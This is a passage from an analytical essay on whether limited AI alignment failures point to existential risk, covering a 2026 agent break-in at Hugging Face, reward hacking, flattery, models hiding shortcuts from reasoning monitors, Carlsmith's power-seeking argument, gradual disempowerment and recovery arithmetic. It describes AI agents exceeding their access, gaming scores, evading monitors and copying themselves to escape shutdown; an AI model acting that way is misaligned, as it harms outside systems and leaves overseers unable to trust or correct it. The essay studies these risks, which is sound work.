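| Attack on a software project | No harm found, though it could have affected many users | Low; one refusal defeated the main attempt |
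| Break-in at Hugging Face | Moderate; it exposed one company's systems and private code | Moderate; it lasted days, and agents stayed active inside OpenAI for another week |

All four would count as deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, unless the damage at Hugging Face exceeded $1.4 billion. Neither account of the break-in suggests damage close to that amount. None of the four is existential, because people could still repair the damage, change the systems and switch off the models responsible.

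Someone who reads about the break-in may still reasonably expect a worse future than they did before. In Greaves's terms, the break-in is bad news rather than an existential catastrophe, because it revealed a danger that already existed. It may even have reduced that danger by prompting OpenAI to improve its safeguards.

### The argument from small failures to large ones

To get from these incidents to existential risk, one needs three premises:

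1. The recorded failures have the same cause as failures that could be existential.
2. That cause will still be at work in more capable systems.
3. Whatever contained the recorded failures will not contain more capable systems.

If all three premises are true, people should expect more capable AI to cause failures that nobody can contain, some of which might be existential. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third, for instance because they expect security to improve as fast as AI does.

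### Whether the causes are the same

OpenAI's inquiry provides the best evidence about what caused the break-in. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the high score it received reinforced the copying. Researchers call this "reward hacking", which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that reward hacking became more common during the training that produced the research model, as did attempts to explore parts of the computer system that the task did not call for.

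ChatGPT's flattery fits the same pattern. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made the chatbot flatter users too much, and explained that the company had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users may give praise a thumbs-up whether or not it is deserved. The Replit case fits less well, because there is no evidence that deleting databases had ever earned the agent a better score. The agent may have failed to predict what its command would do. The recorded failures may therefore have several causes, and a remedy for one might do nothing about another.

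The first premise also requires that the same cause could lead to a takeover. The break-in gives this some support. The agents sought access to Hugging Face's computers only because they thought it might help their scores, and an AI with a more ambitious goal might seek control of much more for the same reason. But the agents' goal was narrow, and one of their leading coordinators seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when it found nothing useful there. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether AI coding assistants sabotage safety research, which is more directly relevant to a takeover. It found no confirmed cases in four leading models, although these included Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than the models in the July incidents.

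A sceptic could blame the two incidents of 2026 on badly designed tests. In both, the models ran without the safeguards that accompany released products. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the agents to avoid using it. The Institute conceded that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". Many tasks in OpenAI's test were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems.

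Some agents may also have misunderstood their situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. If an agent attacks a real company because it thinks the company is simulated, that alone doesn't show it would knowingly harm anyone. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe.

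Mistakes of fact don't explain everything. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the UK test with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. At Hugging Face, agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined it anyway.

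Impossible tasks also arise outside badly designed tests. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI did not intend the task to be impossible, but the agent tried to break through its restrictions to get the files. Ordinary users will make the same kind of mistake, and even a hundredfold reduction in bad behaviour can leave many incidents if enough people use the system. Suppose an agent facing an impossible task attacks an outside system 10% of the time in tests and 0.1% of the time in a finished product. If users accidentally set 100,000 impossible tasks, the agent would still make about 100 attacks.

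### Whether the cause will persist

Some evidence suggests that the problem could grow with capability. Cheating increased as OpenAI's training went on, and agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. More training and longer reasoning are two of the main ways developers make models more capable. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers and wants companies to investigate how the motives behind them arose in training.

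Developers can also change how they train models, and newer models have already behaved better in the UK test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they more often recognised they were being tested.

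A model that recognises more tests can seem to improve without behaving any better in real use. Suppose it attacks in 2% of the tests it recognises and 20% of those it does not. If it recognises 80% of tests, the researchers observe an attack rate of

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 20% = 5.6%.

If a newer model recognises 95% of tests but is otherwise the same, the observed rate falls to

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%.

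The measured problem has almost halved, but each model would still attack 20% of the time when it did not think it was being tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that concludes nobody real will be hurt may attack when it otherwise would not. After the July incident, the UK researchers could not be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right for a model that often decides for invalid reasons that a situation is simulated, because it could make the same mistake when real people are involved, as Mythos 5 did in July.

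### When a failure stops being visible

Developers often try to correct a bad behaviour by penalising it in training, but the penalty may remove only its visible signs. Today's leading models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search this text for evidence of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

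Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that the number grew by the same 26%, to 1,260. The number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

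In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. It doesn't show that the model was deliberately hiding anything, because training favours whatever avoids the penalty, and a model can learn to leave out certain words without planning to deceive. The run was also small and did not produce any of Google's products, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

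A company that has trained away a visible failure therefore needs to check for it in a way the training could not have affected. For example, if the training penalised talk of shortcuts, engineers could inspect the finished solutions. The flattery case shows the risk of stopping at the first improvement. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update in late April 2025, yet for much of May ChatGPT told Brooks that his mathematics was brilliant. Replit's solution was more dependable because it did not rely on changing the agent's behaviour. Whatever an agent has learned, it cannot delete a live database it cannot reach, although it may make the same mistake with something it can reach.

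### Whether containment will keep working

People contained each of the recorded failures, but not always by methods they could rely on again. Lemkin happened to try the restore function, and Brooks happened to consult a second chatbot. In the UK test, the attack on the software project failed because one maintainer was careful. The break-in at Hugging Face largely stalled when the leading agents stopped running for unknown reasons.

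Even a correct warning did not help much. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, almost two weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. The staff also found the message board, but the managers responsible for detecting incidents did not understand its importance.

The investigators also had difficulty finding out afterwards what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, most far too long for a person to read. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators noticed no lies, but could not be confident they would have caught any. If people need AI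 to understand what other AIs have done, more capable systems could make oversight harder even if they were no less aligned.

The case against the third premise is that defences improve too. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its staff must now pause suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. UK AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that UK AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. More capable AI could also help defenders find weaknesses before other AIs exploit them.

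These improvements would probably prevent a repeat of the same incident, but it is less clear that they would stop a different one, because OpenAI tested its new monitoring on events it already understood. The monitoring also depends partly on models writing openly about what they are doing. The agents in July wrote openly, but Google's training run produced a model that mentioned its shortcuts less often. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July 2026 incident doesn't settle the matter for either side, because the outcome of future incidents depends on whether AI or the defences against it improve faster.

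### How much one incident should change an estimate

A single incident can refute a claim that something never happens. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, refuted the claim that AI agents would never cooperate in an attack unless a person told them to. But most claims about existential risk are about probabilities, and how strongly an incident supports such a claim depends on how likely the incident would have been if the claim were false.

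Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that current training methods give models a lasting tendency to pursue high scores against people's wishes. They judge that an incident like the break-in was 90% likely if this is true and 30% likely if it is false, since a faulty test might have caused it anyway. After the incident, the probability that models have this tendency becomes

(0.40 × 0.90) ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30) ≈ 67%.

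A sceptic might answer that a test with so many impossible tasks would lead to a break-in 80% of the time even if models had no such tendency. Using 80% instead of 30%, the probability that models have the tendency rises only from 40% to 43%. The quality of the test therefore matters more than how alarming the incident was. A second break-in in the same sort of test would add less evidence than the first, because whatever explained one would probably explain the other.

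The rest of the argument has to be multiplied in. Say there is a 50% chance that the tendency would persist in far more capable systems, and a 20% chance that such systems would then escape control for good. The probability of a permanent loss of control by this route was

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 4%

before the break-in, and with the 67% estimate it is about 6.7%. These figures are invented, but they show why two people can both take the incident seriously and still disagree about existential risk. It tells them a fair amount about the first number and much less about the last.

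Limited failures cannot provide direct evidence about how likely an unrecoverable one is, because people recovered from every failure they can now study. A long run of recoveries is reassuring about systems of similar ability. It is weaker evidence about more capable ones, just as a sea wall that has held back a hundred one-metre waves may not hold back a three-metre wave. An absence of reported failures would be weaker evidence still, unless researchers could show that models had not merely learned to recognise tests or to leave their shortcuts out of their reasoning.

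## How a limited failure could become existential

People have recovered from every alignment failure on record. They might not recover from a future one if an AI system used its first successes to gain more power until nobody could stop it. Many smaller harms could also weaken a society until it collapsed. Or people could hand over decisions to AI systems one by one until they could no longer take back control.

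### One failure that escalates

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines failures in which an AI would resist people's attempts to correct it. Most technical disasters involve no such resistance. Radioactive material from a ruined reactor, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to stop the cleanup. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so an AI that plans ahead has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from taking them away.

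In the invented pesticide-plant disaster, the AI could do no more harm once engineers had cut it off from the controls. A more strategic system might have copied itself to rented computers beforehand. The copies could earn money online, rent more computers, and pay people to run errands without telling them who their employer was. Cutting the AI off from the plant's controls would then stop the gas leak, but the copies would keep running.

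Any of these steps could fail. Carlsmith points out that an AI skilled at hacking still has to beat the defences in place at the time, that some kinds of science need laboratories, and that a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Defenders would have AI systems of their own, and several misaligned systems might interfere with one another.

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.

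| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
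| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. The same figures give the chance of failures that cost more than $1 trillion but stop short of permanently disempowering humanity:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 8%.

Carlsmith thought that people would probably contain a trillion-dollar failure, which would do about six times as much damage as Hurricane Katrina. That is far less than disempowering everyone, but an AI that could do so much damage while governments were trying to stop it might need only slightly greater abilities to disempower everyone. If so, few failures would fall between the two.

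Carlsmith expected smaller failures to give some warning, and thought they might lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. Nuclear accidents, for instance, helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of this kind. But more capable systems can better predict which attempts people will catch, so warnings may become rarer while the danger grows. Even if everyone understands the danger, some companies may carry on for profit, which puts pressure on their more careful competitors. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is still unsolved although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

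Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from 5% to more than 10% in May 2022. He had called the 5% unstable when he gave it, since low and high guesses for the premises produced totals from about 1% to about 40%. The range is so wide because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, which compounds the disagreements about each one. Giving every premise a probability of 46% produces a total of about 1%, while giving each 86% produces about 40%.

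Some readers thought the original 5% figure far too low. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that it implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* attributes the low figure to the structure of the argument. A catastrophe looks unlikely if six things must go wrong, but one could instead list what must go right. If lasting safety required five achievements, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance of managing all five would be only 59%. Carlsmith had anticipated part of this worry and restated the premises in terms of things going well. The total stayed at about 5%, but Carlsmith had deliberately kept the numbers consistent. Carlsmith also treated the product of the six probabilities as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power without all six premises being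 true.

By December 2026, the first two premises are arguably true already. AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics, agents have planned and carried out a break-in, and companies are competing to build better ones. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the other four alone gives

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

for existential catastrophe, and about 16% for trillion-dollar failures that stop short of disempowerment. This calculation only updates the part of the argument that events have largely settled. Anyone who has followed AI since 2021 would probably want to change the other four numbers too, and the evidence from recent incidents bears mostly on the third.

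### Estimates in late 2026

Some researchers now expect a takeover much sooner than 2070. In November 2026, Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He is concerned that training is teaching models reward hacking, and OpenAI also found reward hacking in the training that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

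Christiano's warning is not directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5%. It covers three years, whereas Carlsmith's estimate covered almost fifty, and "high" could mean 10% to one listener and 60% to another. A takeover is also closer to Carlsmith's fifth premise than to the sixth, because a future run by AIs might still have considerable value. The takeover might not even satisfy the fifth premise if people could later regain control.

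Others expect the necessary technology to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Someone who accepts the 20% and thinks a takeover would require such an explosion has to put the chance of a takeover before 2029 below 20%. Carlsmith doesn't think a takeover would require an explosion, because many systems of similar ability could disempower humanity together.

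Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different sceptical position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon it affects the world will depend largely on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, there may be more time between the first very damaging failure and one that nobody can contain. These views all rest on judgement, because there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

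### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of a takeover the "decisive" hypothesis. It holds that an existential catastrophe would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until some further event caused a collapse that society could not recover from. That last event might be fairly modest, and a healthy society could survive it.

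The argument relies on systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others that depend on it. When one power station fails, for example, neighbouring stations have to carry its load and may fail too. Some effects feed back on their causes. Kasirzadeh describes governments that use AI to increase surveillance, which provokes citizens to resist and leads to more surveillance. Past a certain threshold, a small additional disturbance can change the whole system abruptly.

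Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and household devices give criminals easy ways into computer networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust their governments or the news riot instead of cooperating. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

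Most of the harms in this story come from misuse or badly managed economic change, but alignment failures could accumulate in the same way. Suppose the AI agents that maintain power grids, hospital records and bank systems have all learned to report unfinished jobs as finished. Each false report is a nuisance, and staff correct the ones they notice. Then a severe storm cuts power to half a continent, and engineers discover that most of the backup systems they relied on don't work.

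People may repair each harm before the next one arrives, so whether limited harms build up to a collapse depends on how fast they arrive and how fast people repair them. Suppose that damage to a society starts at 0 and that the society collapses at 40. Every year new harms add 5 points, and people then repair a fraction of the total. If they repair half of it each year, the damage never rises above 10. If they repair only a tenth, the same harms push it past 40 in the sixteenth year.

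Kasirzadeh would reply that the repair rate doesn't stay constant, because the damage affects the institutions that do the repairing. A government that has lost the public's trust finds it harder to raise taxes for a new power grid. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that she considers only the feedback that makes things worse. People notice harm, argue about it, form movements and change laws, so a society would be unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious opposition. This criticism is fair to the 2040 scenario, where hardly anything goes right, but less so to the hypothesis itself, which allows for partial recoveries that become weaker over time.

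A further objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could spread across the world, but not that it would last forever. A worldwide collapse would, however, leave no unaffected region to send help.

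Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. The systems argument supports this version better. She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but acknowledges that researchers still need simulations to test it and methods for calculating how small risks combine. Without these tools, nobody can say whether AI harms are arriving faster than people can repair them.

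### Handing over control by degrees

Humanity could also lose control without a hostile AI or a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately as voters and customers, and less visibly because the systems need their work. For example, someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned wages to spend.

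If AI can do almost all of this work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps humans in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. The company may have no alternative to replacing its staff, even if it regrets doing so. The warning signs could also be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

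Governments would face the same kind of pressure. They have had to educate their citizens and listen to them partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxes and citizens take less part in politics. A state that taxed AI companies might resemble them, and it might also have automated police that never refused an order. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas no matter how much those ideas harmed people.

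These institutions might not restrain each other. A government could, for instance, tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the payment solves an economic problem by making people rely more on the government's goodwill. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

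"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two possible results. In "relative" disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but steadily lose influence. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. At the extreme, people might die out even while the economy grows rapidly.

This could happen without any individual AI being misaligned, because each system might do exactly what its owner asks while together they produce a result nobody wanted. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to economies and states as well as to AI systems, so they say that making each AI obey its designers would not be enough. Misaligned AI could still speed up the process. For example, a chatbot that flatters a minister into trusting its advice removes one more independent human judgement from government.

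An early stage of this process may involve people using AI rather than AI working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that human workers will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with independent agents. If the AI's suggestions lead a team away from what its human members value, but the team is still more productive, its way of working may spread. For instance, a newspaper might gain readers by using AI to choose headlines that its editors dislike, and so force its competitors to do the same.

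Some doubt that the process would go so far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Like Bentham's Bulldog, it also defends handing decisions to aligned AI, which it says might even increase people's effective control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes the compatible point that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, just as a taxi passenger chooses the destination without driving.

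The comparison works only as long as the driver follows the passenger's instructions. The worry about gradual disempowerment is that competition would lead people to give up control without first making sure they could take it back. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may ultimately be right, but wants humanity to make a deliberate, fully informed choice to do so.

Another reply is that people can deal with the problems as they appear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts this with a takeover or a coup, where the danger may become clear only when it is too late. A slow process leaves more time to respond, but it would also weaken the usual ways of responding, such as strikes, protests and elections. Strikes, for example, would lose their force if employers no longer needed workers. People might also ask trustworthy AIs how to avoid disempowerment, but this would help only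 if the people in power asked and then acted on the answer, which might mean losing their positions.

Jedlička expects people to react early, because they respond to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done. A bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing control could provoke mass movements or political conflict well before AI can replace everyone. Such a reaction would make a smooth decline less likely and might save democratic institutions, but it might also lead governments to suppress opposition or fight each other over AI.

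The evidence from oil states supports part of the mechanism, since it concerns real governments that rely less on their citizens. But it doesn't support the claim that the effect would be permanent, because those governments still need people to work, administer and fight for them. Kulveit and colleagues describe an unprecedented situation in which human labour is hardly necessary for anything.

### Recovery

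All three routes raise the question of whether people can recover. Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula that separates this from the question of whether a catastrophe occurs. In simpler notation,

R = C × (1 − Q) + B.

R is the total existential risk, and C is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Q is the probability that, after such a catastrophe, humanity avoids every existential outcome by preserving or recovering what it needs, so 1 − Q is the probability that it does not. B is the probability of an existential outcome without such a catastrophe, for example through a peaceful loss of control.

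As a hypothetical example, let C be 10%, Q 90% and B 2%. The table shows how halving one source of risk at a time changes the total.

| Change | Calculation | Total existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% × 10% + 2% | 3% |
| Halve the chance of catastrophe | 5% × 10% + 2% | 2.5% |
| Halve the chance that preservation or recovery fails | 10% × 5% + 2% | 2.5% |
| Halve the risk that bypasses catastrophe | 10% × 10% + 1% | 2% |

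With these numbers, better recovery plans are worth exactly as much as better prevention of catastrophes, and neither affects the larger part of the risk. Different numbers would give a different order of priority. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that their formula is only an accounting identity, which follows from the rules of probability and provides no estimates of its own.

Carlsmith's figures fit the same formula if a trillion-dollar failure counts as the catastrophe, although Sienicki and Sienicki mean something much worse. C is then 13.5%. Such a failure has a 38% chance (40% × 95%) of becoming existential, so Q is 62%. Multiplying 13.5% by 38% gives the original 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to allow for power-seeking that didn't fit the premises.

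Q is easy to overestimate, because people would have to not only survive but also keep or rebuild a working civilisation and keep or regain influence over its future. Suppose humans are certain to survive a catastrophe, with a 95% chance of rebuilding and a 92% chance of regaining their influence. The chance of both is at most 92%, and it falls to 87% if failing to rebuild and failing to regain influence never happen together.

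A change in Q can also be misleading by itself. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe and 10 of those end without recovery, so Q is 90%. A new safety measure prevents 50 of the recoverable catastrophes and 2 of the unrecoverable ones. Of the 48 that remain, 8 end without recovery, so Q drops to about 83%. Someone who looked only at Q would think the measure had made matters worse, but it reduced existential risk from 1% to 0.8%.

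The chance of recovery after a worldwide collapse is very uncertain. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people are spread across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so the end of today's institutions need not mean the end of humanity. Recovery would not have to recreate those institutions either. The number of deaths is a poor guide to the chance of recovery, because two disasters that kill the same number of people can lead to very different futures if only one spares the knowledge and organisation needed to rebuild.

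Survivors would have some advantages over the people who built the first industrial civilisation. They would inherit books, tools and vast amounts of refined metal, and would know that engines, vaccines and electricity are possible. But earlier generations would have used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Past collapses offer limited help in weighing these points because they were regional. People who lived through them could trade with and learn from their neighbours, which survivors of a global collapse could not do.

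Preparation could make a limited failure less likely to become existential. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If a country can run its water supply and hospitals without AI, for example, it can switch off a dangerous system for a month without losing either. Otherwise, switching the system off might itself be a disaster, and officials might hesitate until it had spread further.

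### An opponent that prevents another attempt

Recovery is harder if the cause of the catastrophe is still active and intelligent. After a pandemic or a war, survivors can keep trying to rebuild, and a failed attempt doesn't usually make the next one harder. Suppose that they have a 5% chance of success each decade. Over 500 years, the chance that they succeed at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

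Now suppose that people have the same 5% chance of overthrowing a superintelligence in the first decade, but that the AI studies each failed attempt and halves the chance of the next, so the probabilities are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. Their total chance of success never rises above about 10%, however many centuries they keep trying. The halving is invented, but it shows that when an AI learns from each attempt, a long future can add very little to the chance of recovery.

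Besides learning from rebellions, the AI might monitor communications, keep control of energy and chip factories, and stop anyone from building a rival AI. Carlsmith notes that misaligned AIs might survive conditions that people could not, and that biological weapons might not affect them. Deleting every backup copy might require shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. People would have to do this while depending on those computers for food, medicine and defence.

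Carlsmith warns against assuming that an AI better than humans would have every physically possible skill. Several AIs with different goals might fight one another, which could give people an opportunity or destroy what they need to survive.

If neither side could win without unacceptable losses, people might agree to share power with the AI or to confine it to some part of the world. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would be stable. An AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its power, and it would have more opportunities to do so the longer the truce lasted.

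## The argument for putting existential risk first

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the reverse.

Anyone who counts only the deaths of people now alive should side with the majority. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the first war kills about 8.1 billion, and the second also kills the remaining 82 million. But the second war also prevents the lives of everyone who would have descended from those 82 million. Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, gives this so much weight because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so almost all of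 civilisation's possible history is still to come.

The comparison assumes that the survivors of the first war would rebuild. If they were unlikely to, the first war would already have destroyed most of the future's expected value, leaving less for the second to destroy.

Stefan Schubert and colleagues put a version of the comparison to 1,251 members of the British public, with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%, as The Psychologist reports. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that at first only 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad. This rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many people, it seems, hadn't been thinking about the distant future until someone mentioned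 it, though the survey doesn't show who is right.

Parfit's comparison leads to a general argument about priorities:

1. The future could hold enormous value.
2. An existential catastrophe would destroy most of it.
3. People can lower the probability of such a catastrophe.
4. Someone who wants to do good impartially should choose the action with the highest expected value.
5. Therefore, reducing existential risk should come before preventing lesser harms.

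The second premise is true by definition. The third is too weak as it stands, because the conclusion depends on how far people can lower the probability and what they would have to give up to do so. Defenders usually reply that the future is so valuable that even a tiny reduction would be enough.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom supports this reply by counting lives. Suppose the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, and each of them lives for 100 years. The number of future lives is

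10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶,

or ten thousand trillion. A millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. Cutting existential risk by that amount saves

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

in expectation, which is 100 million. The invented disaster at the pesticide plant would have to happen 25,000 times to kill as many people.

Bostrom considers 10¹⁶ a conservative figure because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. When he includes both, he estimates a potential of 10⁵² lives or more. The calculation assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet.

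Bostrom then proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose a government can either lower existential risk from 10% to 9.9% or prevent an AI failure that is certain to kill a million people but would not affect existential risk. Under maxipok, the government should choose the first option, even if the failure would kill a billion people.

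Bostrom doesn't regard maxipok as an absolute principle, since he says there are clearly other moral ends. He intends it only to guide people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, because he thinks such altruism is too scarce to use on inefficient projects. Some critics object that the rule leaves out lasting changes to the future that fall short of existential catastrophe.

Maxipok also differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can eliminate existential risk completely, so the worst case is always that humanity is about to die out. Someone following maximin would therefore choose whatever is best if extinction is imminent, which according to Bostrom is to enjoy the time left.

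### If the danger continues

Bostrom's calculation treats a 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk as a 10⁻⁸ chance of securing all 10¹⁶ lives. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that existential risks recur, so humanity would have to survive the dangers of the next ten million centuries, not just this one. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long would require keeping the risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15–20% for this century alone, roughly 100,000 times higher.

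A second paper by Thorstad, *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model to show how much this matters. Let each century be worth v, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives to the end of it. The chance of surviving one century is (1 − r), the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

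v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. Every term in the sum contains one factor of (1 − r) for surviving this century. Replacing that factor with 1 − (1 − f)r makes the future worth v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r. The gain is therefore

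v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r − v(1 − r)/r = v × fr/r = fv.

The risk r has cancelled out. The table shows why, using a 10% cut in this century's risk.
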